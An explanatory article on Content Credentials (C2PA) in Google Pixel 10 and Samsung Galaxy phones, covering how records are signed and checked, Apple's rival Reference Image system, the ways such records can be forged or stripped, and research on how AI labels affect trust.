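# Content Credentials on Google Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones

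## What Content Credentials are and how they reached phones

Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's provenance, meaning how the file was made and later changed. A camera, phone or editing program attaches the record to the file, and anyone who receives the file can check which product made the record and whether the file has been altered since. Professional cameras had the technology first. In 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached Content Credentials to images that its owner had edited or generated with AI tools, while Google's Pixel 10 attached them to every JPEG from its camera app.

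Realistic AI images make fakes easy to believe. Apple (2026), introducing its own system for verified photographs, concluded that looking real is no longer enough when a photo has to prove that something happened. AI images also make real photos easy to deny, because anyone embarrassed by a photo can now call it synthetic. Such denials are older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls frequent claims that real footage from places like Syria was false. In response, his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS and developers at the Guardian Project began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago. They also argued for an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera and took the idea to several large technology companies, including Apple, but Gregory thinks they were too early.

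Content Credentials are records of how an image was made or edited. The product that makes or edits the image creates the record at the time, and a checking tool later reads and verifies it. The tool does not search the picture itself for signs of AI, which is another way to deal with fakes.

### The CAI, C2PA and Content Credentials

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, distinguishes three names that writers often use interchangeably. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a community that Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance technology, and it publishes free software tools for that purpose. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard, which people also commonly call C2PA. Content Credentials is the public name for the records that follow the standard, and their icon is a small "cr" pin.

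Adobe belongs to both organisations, which probably adds to the confusion. According to C2PA's *News* page, Adobe founded C2PA in February 2021 with Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic, and the first full specification followed in January 2022. Google joined the steering committee in February 2024. A company can build the standard into its products without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee, but it cannot approve itself as a trustworthy signer.

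### How an app makes the record, and how a tool checks it

To add Content Credentials to a new JPEG, a phone's camera app assembles a manifest, the data structure that holds the record inside the file. It starts with statements about the photo, which the standard calls "assertions". C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard kinds, two of which are compulsory.

One compulsory assertion lists actions and, under C2PA's implementation guidance, must show whether the app created the file, as when a camera takes a photo, or opened an existing file for editing. A separate field gives the type of source. The terms for this field in C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) distinguish a file that a device captured from one that an AI model generated or a person edited. An editing program that later changes the photo can add its own manifest and list the earlier version as an "ingredient",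 so the file accumulates a history.

The other required assertion ties the manifest to this particular image with a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. The same data always produce the same number, but changing even one pixel produces an unrelated one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or roughly 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second image with the same hash as the first. The app excludes the part of the file that holds the manifest from the calculation, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

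Next the app gathers the assertions into a structure called the claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that has a public counterpart. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The signature covers the claim, which covers the assertions, including one that contains the hash of the image. Any later change to the image or the assertions therefore causes a mismatch that a check can detect.

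A public key doesn't show whose it is, so the app also attaches a certificate, a signed statement by a certification authority that the key belongs to an approved product. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the maker must first put the product through a technical and security evaluation in the C2PA Conformance Program, and the authority may also demand evidence from the device's hardware before it issues a certificate. The certificate includes the product's security rating. The Pixel 10's camera app earned Assurance Level 2, the higher of the two ratings that existed at its launch. The certificate identifies the product and not the photographer, since the core standard deliberately provides no way to attribute a file to a person.

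The recipient's checking tool then works through the same material:

1. It recalculates the hash from the image and compares the result with the number in the manifest.
2. It uses the public key to verify the signature.
3. It traces the certificate back to a certification authority and looks for that authority on the trust list, the list of authorities whose certificates the tool accepts.

The third step matters because anyone can generate a pair of keys, write "Leica" or "Google" into a homemade certificate, and produce a mathematically sound signature. Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025) compares the trust list to the lists web browsers use to decide which websites' certificates to accept. C2PA keeps a separate list because its authorities have to vouch for the products that make provenance records, rather than for websites.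 It introduced an official list with version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024, but ran it internally and unofficially until the Conformance Program took over in 2025. Tools may still accept certificates from the older interim list but are not required to.

A record would ordinarily become invalid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the app can obtain a trusted time-stamp, a signed statement that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. Years later, a tool can use the time-stamp to confirm that the certificate was still valid when the app used it.

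### What a valid record means

A valid result means that an approved product signed these statements and that the file has not changed since. For an ordinary Pixel 10 photo, Google's Photos app displays "Media captured with a camera", which describes how the image was made. The scene may still have been staged, and the caption may give the wrong city or year. The photographer may also have pointed the phone at an AI image on a screen, and the label would still be literally correct. Gregory describes this as a common attack, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display.

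C2PA's 2025 paper states that Content Credentials do not show whether provenance data are "true", only whether they are well-formed, untampered with and from a signer on a known trust list. Appelquist, Samsung's open source strategist, says in *Authenticity and the Future of the Web* that the standard does not "solve" misinformation but gives people information they can use to make their own decisions.

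An attacker who tampers with the phone's software, or with the data on their way from the sensor, can get a genuine signature on a false image. C2PA's public material plays down this further limit. Its FAQs assert that faking Content Credentials would require "breaking current cryptographic standards", which is true of forging a signature without the key but not of this kind of tampering. Apple, which has a competing product to promote, raises the same objection against systems that sign a photo only after software has processed it. Google's own engineers concede the point. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security patches. A valid record is thus strong evidence about what happened to the file after signing, but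 its reliability about anything earlier depends on the product that signed it.

A failed check does not prove that a photo was forged. The hash depends on the file's data, not on what the picture looks like, so a website that shrinks a photo to save space can break the link between the photo and its credentials, just as a forger can. IPTC notes that the tools cannot tell a malicious change from an innocent one. Missing Content Credentials do not show that a photo is fake or AI-made either, because most images never had them and anyone can delete them.

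Content Credentials still have an advantage over older metadata, because their signature makes changes detectable. Almost every digital camera writes EXIF data into its photos, with labelled fields for the camera model, the date, the exposure and sometimes the location. These fields are unsigned, so anyone with a free program can change the date or the camera model, and the file will show no sign of it. A manifest can hold the same fields as one of its assertions. Changing the date then invalidates the signature, while the original entry remains attributable to the product that signed it. Both kinds of metadata are equally easy to delete, and the free program ExifTool can remove either.

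### The state of the standard

The specification is still changing. In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3, which supports live video and plain text and describes edits such as resizing in more detail. By July 2026, IPTC was directing its readers to version 2.4.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also taken up the specification. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* entry listed it as a Draft International Standard, ISO/DIS 22144, open for comment by ISO's members. The German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Authenticity of Information*, dates the draft to January 2025. The draft was on a fast track, so a favourable vote would lead directly to publication. At least one professional body, ASIS&T, voted against it, mainly because it referred to outdated editions of other standards, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. Appelquist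 fairly describes the specification as on its way to becoming an ISO standard, though it is not one yet.

### From professional cameras to phones

Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon followed, mostly with photojournalism in mind. IPTC's July 2026 survey lists Sony's Alpha 1 and Alpha 9 III, Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and high-end Leica and Nikon models that use older versions of the standard. Canon designed its authenticity system specifically for news organisations. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony has since opened its service to individual photographers, who need a licence for it. For most of this period, signing photos with a camera required expensive equipment and often a job at a news organisation.

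Samsung announced the Galaxy S25 on 22 January 2025 and joined C2PA at the same time. *Samsung's Galaxy S25 to support AI image provenance* (Watson, 2025) quotes Adobe's Andy Parsons calling Samsung "the first smartphone manufacturer to adopt this standard". Google also claimed a "first" when it presented the Pixel 10 in August 2025. The headline of *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025) is inaccurate, because Samsung had announced support for the Galaxy S25 seven months earlier.

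Adobe's and Google's claims are compatible. Adobe's covers any use of the standard by a phone maker, and the Galaxy S25 was the first phone to use it. But Samsung used it only to label images made or edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) pointed out that an ordinary photo from the S25 had no C2PA data at all. Google's claim is narrower and concerns signing ordinary photos when they are taken. Lynch and Hanna describe the Pixel 10 line as the first with Content Credentials "built in across every photo created by Pixel Camera", and Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images* more usefully describes it as the first use of the standard within a phone's native camera app.

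Both claims also leave out separate apps and components. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How it works* page lists ProofMode, an app that grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project and lets anyone take signed photos and videos on a phone. It also lists Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a phone chip whose camera system supports Content Credentials with software from Truepic. Starting in 2025, an owner no longer had to know about such an app and remember to open it.

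Other phones have followed. In February 2026 Leica (2026) introduced the Leitzphone, a £1,700 handset made with Xiaomi, in which a dedicated security chip adds signed metadata to original images. In May Google announced Content Credentials for videos from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). Apple took another route in September with the iPhone 18 Pro, which has a "Reference Image" mode in which the camera sensor signs the raw picture data under Apple's own system instead of the C2PA standard. The owner has to switch this mode on before taking the photo, whereas the Pixel's camera app signs each JPEG automatically.

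## Signing a photo as it is taken: the Pixel 10

Google gives every JPEG from the Pixel 10's camera app a capture record, meaning Content Credentials made when the owner takes the photo, whereas Samsung labelled only AI images. Lynch and Hanna justify this with research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that unlabelled images are not AI when only AI images are labelled. Google prefers to separate media that come with verifiable proof of how they were made from media that do not. Under that scheme, a forged capture record is harmful because it puts a fake among the images that people have reason to believe.

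### From start-up to signature

Google's certification authority must decide whether to issue a certificate to a phone that it cannot inspect and that might be running altered software. Most of the design is meant to give the authority evidence about that phone.

The phone starts producing the evidence when it powers on. The Tensor G5, the Pixel 10's main processor, supports a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The processor holds an initial secret, and each stage of start-up computes a new secret from the previous one and a hash of the software due to run next. If someone has replaced part of that software, the later secrets won't match those of a normal start. Google combines this with Remote Key Provisioning, in which its servers supply the phone's attestation certificates over the internet, so the phone does not depend on a long-lived key from the factory.

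The camera app then requests a signing key. The Titan M2, a separate security chip, generates the key pair and keeps the private key. The chip has the top grade for resistance to attack under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, so extracting a key from it should be very hard.

Next the phone sends Google's authority the public key with a key attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence about the device, its software and the app asking for the key. It allows the authority to check:

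- that the private key originated inside the Titan M2;
- that the phone is a genuine physical device and started securely into a version of Android that Google has certified;
- how recently the phone received security patches, both for Android and for the lower-level software that starts it;
- that the request came from a registered app, which the authority recognises by the app's name and its developer's signature.

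If the checks succeed, the authority issues a certificate for the public key. When the owner presses the shutter, the app assembles the manifest, the Titan M2 signs the claim, and the app stores the signed manifest in the JPEG. Other developers can use the same Android features to sign photos from their own apps.

### Assurance Level 2

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page defines an assurance level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. The rating therefore applies to the product's design, not to individual photos. Applicants must explain how their product generates and stores keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and exploits. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, Level 1 allows more flexibility, while Level 2 requires stricter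 controls, including hardware-backed ones. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but the certificate for a particular copy may state a lower one.

In September 2025 Google said that Android apps were the only mobile apps that could reach Level 2. It reasoned that the programme requires evidence rooted in hardware, which Android's key attestation provides. Lynch and Hanna do not explain what an iPhone lacks. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, say that both Android and iOS run apps in well-protected environments and have services that can attest that the expected app is running unmodified. The obstacle for iPhone apps may therefore have been the particular evidence that C2PA wanted rather than weaker security in general.

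The rating applies to the camera app on the Pixel 10 line. It does not automatically extend to the Pixel 8 and 9, because they have earlier Tensor processors and Google's account of its secure start-up refers to the Tensor G5. Jetstream expected the two older models to gain video signing within weeks of Google's May announcement, but an announcement about video does not establish that they sign still photos.

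### One key and certificate for each photo

Suppose a nurse posts a holiday photo under her own name and later sends a newspaper an anonymous photo of conditions in her hospital. If her phone signed both photos with the same private key, both files would contain the matching public key. Anyone who compared the files could conclude that they came from one phone and identify her from the holiday post.

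The Pixel 10 avoids this by using each key and certificate for only one photo, so nobody can link two photos by comparing their public keys. A reflection in a window or a location in the EXIF data could still identify the nurse, but her Content Credentials would not connect the two pictures.

Google also had to avoid learning who took which photo. Certification authorities commonly ask for a user account to prevent fraudulent requests, but that would have left a record on Google's servers linking people to their certificates. Key attestation makes the account unnecessary because it lets the authority verify that a request comes from a genuine app on a secure phone without knowing whose phone it is. Google also has a policy against logging IP addresses and similar information, though this is a weaker protection than the separate keys because owners have to trust Google to follow it.

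A drawback of unlinkable photos is that if an investigator proves that one phone signed a fake, nothing in the keys identifies the other photos from that phone. Google would probably struggle to find those photos and revoke their credentials.

### Time-stamps without a connection

The trusted time-stamps that keep a record verifiable after its certificate expires normally come from a server, which an offline phone cannot reach. Google therefore built a time-stamp service into the Pixel 10. The phone keeps a clock in a secure environment, separate from the Android clock that the owner can change. It synchronises this clock with a trusted source while online and keeps it running offline, so it can sign its own time-stamp as the owner takes the photo. It presumably also stores unused certificates, since each photo needs a new one and an offline phone cannot request one.

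The clock keeps trusted time only while the phone stays on. If the battery dies, recharging the phone won't restore the trusted time without a connection. C2PA's implementation guidance describes another solution, adding a time-stamp later. A late time-stamp proves only that the signed file existed by then, and it must be added before the certificate expires.

With Google's solution, anyone viewing a photo taken offline must trust the phone for both the picture and the time. If a server provided the time-stamp, a second party would vouch for the time. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, argues that a provenance system should ensure that the camera and the checking tool agree on the time-stamp. It finds that C2PA's specifications make only two security claims: that a tool can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain parts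 of the file. The standard therefore offers little assurance about the time-stamp, and the accuracy of a Pixel photo's time depends on Google's own clock and software.

### Why a protected key is not enough

In August 2026 the researcher David Buchanan showed that Google's caveat about the integrity of the app and the operating system mattered, because a compromised Android phone could give an AI image a valid Pixel capture record. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have replied publicly.

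When the phone takes an ordinary photo, software reduces noise in the sensor's output, adjusts colours and compresses the result into a JPEG before the app computes the hash and requests a signature. The Titan M2 can keep the private key secret, but Google's description doesn't include any way for the chip to compare the finished image with what the sensor recorded. The signature proves that the right key signed the claim, but one can infer that the pixels came from the sensor only if the software in between worked as intended.

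Young and colleagues describe the same weakness in devices generally. They write that most platforms can stop an attacker from copying a key but have very limited means of stopping an unauthorised program from using it. They considered the problem "relatively tractable" on phones and cited the Pixel design as an example. Their report appeared in January, seven months before Buchanan's demonstration, and now looks somewhat optimistic about phones. Their comparison with PCs still seems right, because a PC's owner can usually replace or modify any program on it, while Android and iOS are built to prevent that.

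A Pixel capture record remains useful evidence for most purposes, because few people would compromise a phone to alter a holiday photo or a picture of a scratched car. But a government or a well-funded group might have both the skill and the motive to forge a photo of a massacre or of a politician taking a bribe. In such a case, a valid record should be one piece of evidence among several.

Google's certificate authority could limit future forgeries by refusing certificates to phones that lack a particular security fix, since key attestation shows how recently a phone was patched. Forged images that already have a valid signature are harder to deal with. Young and colleagues want C2PA to update its lists of trusted signers after incidents, but removing Google's authority from the trust list would also cast doubt on every genuine Pixel photo.

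A more thorough remedy would protect the image from the moment the sensor produces it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a camera in which an authenticated sensor sends data along a protected hardware path to a secure enclave, an isolated part of the processor, for processing and signing. Trusted hardware would also supply the time and location, and the output would be an ordinary C2PA manifest that existing tools could read. The paper calls this protection "an order of magnitude stronger" than software alone, which is best read as a figure of speech. Google says it is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that reach deeper into the hardware.

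### Apple Reference Image

In Apple's Reference Image mode, the first signature comes from the iPhone 18 Pro's camera sensor. According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Choosing the mode restarts the sensor in a restricted state, in which its firmware cannot modify the raw pixel data. The sensor signs the data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. A separate security processor signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length.

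Raw sensor data are not yet a viewable picture, so Apple calls the signed package a "digital negative". If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed so that not even Apple can see the data they process. The servers verify the signature, check that the sensor belongs to that phone, apply the minimum processing and sign the finished reference image. The owner also keeps the normal photo and can edit it freely. Anyone who compares that photo with the reference image can see what the owner removed or added.

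If the hardware works as Apple describes, someone who takes over the phone's operating system cannot substitute a different picture before the first signature. This is a substantial improvement on the Pixel. In case these protections fail, an AI model also scores how closely the raw data match the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor. If one camera's photos deviate too far, Apple can revoke every reference image from it. Outsiders cannot tell which images came from the same phone, because all the images have the same Apple signature. This anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, as developers on Hacker News and Reddit pointed out in discussions that InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) covers.

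Apple and Google also date photos differently. An iPhone requests a signed time from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. It obtains another after the photo, and Apple guarantees that the photo was taken between the two times. If the phone has no signal from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., the window is eight hours. A Pixel that stayed on would give a single time for the same photo, but the recipient would have to trust the phone's own clock.

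Apple is less fair to its competitors on this point. It says earlier systems took their time-stamps from the device's general operating system, but the Pixel 10 does not. It also warns that C2PA-based approaches can tie an image to a particular device or person, a risk Google designed its single-use keys to remove.

Reference Image is much less convenient than the Pixel's automatic signing. Apple (2026) says in its launch announcement that the feature uses the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) also reports launch restrictions in China and the EU. The owner has to switch the feature on beforehand and send the negative to Apple afterwards. A photojournalist on assignment may well go to this trouble, but a passer-by who sees a police officer hit someone will probably just open the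 camera and shoot. On a Pixel 10, that photo would already have a capture record.

Apple's system is also less open. Any tool that supports C2PA can read a Pixel's record. Other companies' apps can display reference images through interfaces that Apple provides in iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27, but only Apple develops and signs the images. Apple also keeps secret how its fraud model works, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing the details would help attackers. *Signing Right Away* combines protection at the sensor with C2PA output, at least in theory, so better security alone did not require Apple to leave the shared standard.

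### Photographing a screen

Neither signing design prevents someone from photographing an AI image on a screen. Apple's fraud model may not help, because the data would come from a genuine Apple sensor. Gregory notes that Apple does not specify in its technical account whether its analysis checks for photographed screens, although specialist capture apps have done so for some time.

This method requires far less skill than compromising a phone, so moving the signature into the sensor does little to discourage a casual forger. To prevent it, a phone maker would have to add a separate test of the scene, as Sony has done for its cameras. Google describes no comparable test for the Pixel 10.

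## Recording AI edits: Samsung Galaxy and Google Photos

A capture record describes a photo only up to the moment the camera app saves it. If the owner later erases a passer-by or crops the photo, the editing program has to add an edit record, which consists of Content Credentials naming the tool or the kind of change. Samsung adds edit records only for its AI tools. Google Photos, which runs on Android phones and iPhones, also adds them, but its rule for when to do so depends on whether the photo already has a record.

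### Samsung's AI labels

Android Authority reported that, at the Galaxy S25's launch, Samsung named five tools whose output might get Content Credentials. Generative Edit removes or moves objects and fills in the gaps, Portrait Studio turns a photo of a person into a stylised portrait, and Sketch to Image and Drawing Assist make pictures from rough drawings. The fifth, AI Sticker, is part of the keyboard. The list was probably incomplete, since PetaPixel also got a Content Credentials record after using AI to remove lens flare from a photo.

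When the owner uses one of these tools, the phone displays a notice that it is adding a watermark and Content Credentials. The visible watermark is the text "AI-generated content" in the bottom left corner of the image. In Samsung's Gallery app, the photo's information panel lists the AI tools, and a "cr" button opens the edit history. According to Farooqui (2025), the history shows the device, the date and time of the edits, and the AI tools used.

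Anyone can read the watermark without special software, and it stays on the image if an upload strips the metadata, but the owner can crop it out. The signed record contains more detail, but a cropped screenshot removes both.

Samsung's Gallery could display the record, but the public Content Credentials checking page did not at first recognise Samsung's certificate, so a recipient could not tell a genuine Samsung record from a fake. This matters even for an AI label, because someone could attach a fake Samsung record to a real, embarrassing photo to make it look synthetic.

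In August 2025 Samsung extended the feature to all its phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, Samsung's version of Android. Owners only had to update the Gallery app, because the editing software, not the camera, creates the record.

The Galaxy S26 does not appear to sign ordinary photos either. In its launch announcement, Samsung (2026) mentions a visible watermark on images from Photo Assist, its set of AI editing tools, but does not mention Content Credentials. In November, *Samsung could let you turn off the AI watermark* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) still described Samsung's credentials as a feature for images edited with certain AI tools.

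In test software for the S26, they also found a setting that turns off the visible watermark. An owner who turned it off would see a warning that they are responsible for obeying any laws on labelling AI content. The code is unfinished and Samsung may never release it. Gangwar and AssembleDebug expect the signed record to remain even with the watermark off, but a recipient would have to look for it to learn that the owner had used AI.

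### Google Photos' rule

Google Photos adds a record after any edit, including a simple crop, if the photo already has valid Content Credentials. Otherwise, it adds a record only after an AI edit. Lynch and Hanna described this rule for JPEGs in 2025, and Google now applies it to videos too, according to its help page. The rule covers the mobile apps but not the website, and the app may fail to sign edits made offline.

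Google Photos summarises the edit history as "Edited with AI tools" or "Edited with non-AI tools". Some other companies' programs record an edit but not whether AI was involved, and the app then displays "May have been edited by AI tools".

Google doesn't explain why a crop alone does not start a record. One likely reason is that the record would be nearly useless, because it would show that someone had cropped the file but not where the file came from. A record that starts with an AI edit doesn't show the file's origin either. It confirms the edit made in Google Photos, but the original file might already have been a fake. Someone could take an AI-generated image with no record, erase one small object, and end up with a signed file labelled "Edited with AI tools". A recipient might easily mistake it for a real photo with some retouching.

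Suppose someone photographs a street, then crops one copy of the picture and uses AI to erase a rubbish bin from another. In the table, they edit in Samsung's Gallery on the Galaxy and in Google Photos on the other two phones.

| Version of the photo | Samsung Galaxy | Pixel 10 | Older phone without capture records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | No record | Capture record: "Media captured with a camera" | No record |
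| Cropped | No record | Capture record, plus "Edited with non-AI tools" | No record |
| Bin erased with AI | Edit record and visible watermark | Capture record, plus "Edited with AI tools" | Edit record: "Edited with AI tools" |

A Galaxy owner who edits in Google Photos would get the results in the last column. If someone deletes the record and any watermark from the AI-edited version, the file from the Galaxy or the older phone looks just like an unedited photo from the same phone. On the Pixel 10, the altered photo would lack the record that an unedited photo would have.

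### Where "AI" begins

These labels don't cover all uses of AI, because phones also use it on ordinary photos. According to The Gadgeteer's *Why Samsung’s AI Phone Still Asks for Permission*, the S26 learns the noise pattern of its sensor and uses that pattern to clean up dim photos. Samsung describes a watermark for Photo Assist but not for this automatic processing. Google applies its AI label to generative tools "where new pixels are created", such as Magic Eraser, and counts cropping and rotating as non-AI edits.

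Taken literally, Google's phrase would cover almost every digital photo. Each point on a typical camera sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, so about two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photo are estimates. Those estimates are based on nearby measurements of the scene, whereas Magic Eraser has no measurements of the wall behind the bin and has to generate a plausible replacement.

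The Pixel 10 Pro's long-range zoom falls between the two. It enlarges a small part of the picture and uses a generative model to add detail that the lens could not resolve. Although the owner has only pressed the shutter, the model might turn a blurred shop sign into crisp letters that were never on it. This ought to count as AI under Google's test for edits.

Lynch and Hanna write that the camera app attaches the description the C2PA specification prescribes for each capture mode. They do not mention zoom, but this means a zoomed photo can have a different label from a standard one. The standard label, "Media captured with a camera", would on its own mislead anyone trying to read the sign.

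The labels also don't distinguish minor AI edits from major ones. A photo gets the same "Edited with AI tools" label whether the edit removed a rubbish bin or a witness. Samsung's watermark is worse, because it marked PetaPixel's photo of a real tree as "AI-generated content" when AI had only removed the flare. Meta had a similar problem with its "Made with AI" label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" after users complained that the label had been wrongly applied to their images.

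### The dispute over labelling only AI images

PetaPixel called Samsung's approach "backward" in February 2025. When AI images have records and real photos do not, a forger can make an AI image look real by deleting its record. This would not work if every real photo had a record, because people would distrust a picture without one. PetaPixel partly blamed the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it said had shifted its marketing in 2024 from verifying real photos towards identifying AI images.

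PetaPixel is right about the forger's incentives, but its solution works only if nearly all real photos have Content Credentials. Until they do, distrusting every picture without them would mean doubting most honest photographers' work.

Google's objection is about how people interpret a missing label. The term "implied truth effect" comes from *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which studied fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines, not AI labels on images. In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the other group, they averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. True headlines averaged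 0.530 in the first group and 0.542 in the second. These differences are small, though the increase for headlines without a warning was about a third as large as the effect of the warnings.

The second experiment used a blunter label and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers labeled three-quarters of the false headlines "FALSE", that figure fell to 16.1% for the labeled ones and rose to 36.2% for the unlabeled ones.

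Trusting unlabelled headlines more can be rational. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 20 of those as false. Of the 80 unmarked headlines, 30 are false, so the chance that an unmarked one is false has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. Readers are right to trust the unmarked group more, but they will also trust the 30 false headlines in it more. If the fact-checkers also mark 20 headlines as true, 60 unmarked ones remain and half are false, so readers can no longer infer anything from a missing mark. Pennycook and colleagues predicted this with a more general model and then tested it. When they also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

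This supports Google's decision to sign real photos, although a capture record, unlike a "TRUE" stamp, does not vouch for the story.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on images, which is closer to the situation on phones. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

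The labels helped a little with false claims illustrated by AI images. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. However, the groups that saw labels were more likely than the first group to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, those groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

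The researchers offer the implied truth effect as one explanation. Another is that AI labels distract people from older tricks, such as using a real photo out of context. The experiment measured belief in the claims, not whether people took unlabelled images for real photos, so it supports Google's argument only indirectly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi of AI labels on headlines, which didn't find this side effect. The effect therefore seems real in some settings, but small. It is a weaker argument against Samsung's approach than how easily the label can be deleted.

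Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested labels on real photos in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showing news previews to 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States. A full panel with the photo's source, date, location and edits raised trust in the news outlet by half a point on a seven-point scale, while the Content Credentials logo alone raised it by only 0.13 points. The Pixel's label, "Media captured with a camera", is much closer to the logo than to the full panel, so it may not reassure people much. Trust rose even though the researchers had to invent some of the details in the panels, so a convincing label can evidently reassure people who have not verified it.

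Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* says Google recommends prominent AI labels where deceptive content could do serious harm. But Google objects that a simple "AI or not" label can make it harder to judge whether content is trustworthy. Google's *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context* gives the example of an image that is not AI-generated but appears out of context.

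Google's practice is more like Samsung's than one would expect from this argument. On an older phone, Google Photos also labels AI edits and leaves ordinary photos unlabelled, because an editing app cannot determine where an unsigned JPEG came from. Google avoids the problem it describes only when the camera signs the photo first.

### Samsung's defence

Samsung's executives answered questions about this in February 2026, the morning after the S26 launch. In *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung's selling tickets*, a report for The Verge, Hollister (2026) recounts telling them that metadata tools like C2PA had "utterly failed" and asking for new ideas. Won-Joon Choi, who runs research and development for Samsung's phones, agreed that it had become hard to tell real photos from fakes. He argued that C2PA still gives people who want it a way to confirm that an image was made with AI,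 and that the industry has to solve the wider problem together.

Choi's defence works when nobody has tried to hide the use of AI. A newspaper that receives a reader's photo could learn from the record that the reader had used AI to improve it, perhaps without realising that this mattered. The record doesn't help if the reader deletes it.

His appeal to the industry is only partly convincing. Samsung can't make other companies' apps preserve or display its records, but it could sign its own camera's photos without waiting for anyone, as Google had done six months earlier. The S26 also has Knox Vault, separate secure hardware for sensitive data, so Samsung probably isn't held back by the lack of a safe place for a signing key.

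Another journalist asked the panel whether a Christmas card made with Samsung's tools really needed to say "AI-generated content". Drew Blackard, who manages Samsung's American phone range, replied that Samsung added the watermark and metadata mainly because customers were concerned about authenticity. He said Samsung might let people remove the watermark if they wanted to and if there were other ways to address that concern. Signing ordinary photos would be one way, since Galaxy owners could then prove that a real photo came from a camera.

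## Checking a shared photo, and why the number of signing phones matters

A signed photo proves something to other people only if they can read the record. In Google Photos, the recipient opens the picture, taps "More" and then "About", and scrolls to "How this was made". According to Google, the panel names the company that signed each piece of information, for example "Info by Google LLC", and lists the latest signer first. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) reports that the label for a panorama adds "multiple images were combined". It also reports that a photo taken with the Pixel 10 Pro's 30x to 100x zoom is labeled "Edited with AI tools", which warns someone trying to read a distant shop sign in it.

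For an AI edit made on a Galaxy phone, the recipient can open the information panel in Samsung's Gallery and tap the "cr" button.

The public Content Credentials page works in a web browser, so the recipient doesn't need a particular phone. But Weatherbed complains in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* that people have to save the file and upload it themselves, or install a browser extension that flags media with credentials. How they save the file can also matter. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credentials when saved with the site's download button but lost them when saved with a right-click.

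In September 2026, Google Messages began letting people check Content Credentials in the chats where they receive many of their photos. The recipient presses and holds the message, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made". According to Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, this works for photos, videos and audio, but only in the Android app, not in Messages for web. Google's Gemini app has also read Content Credentials since May, and Google promised the same for Search and Chrome within months in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*.

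### Valid, invalid or missing

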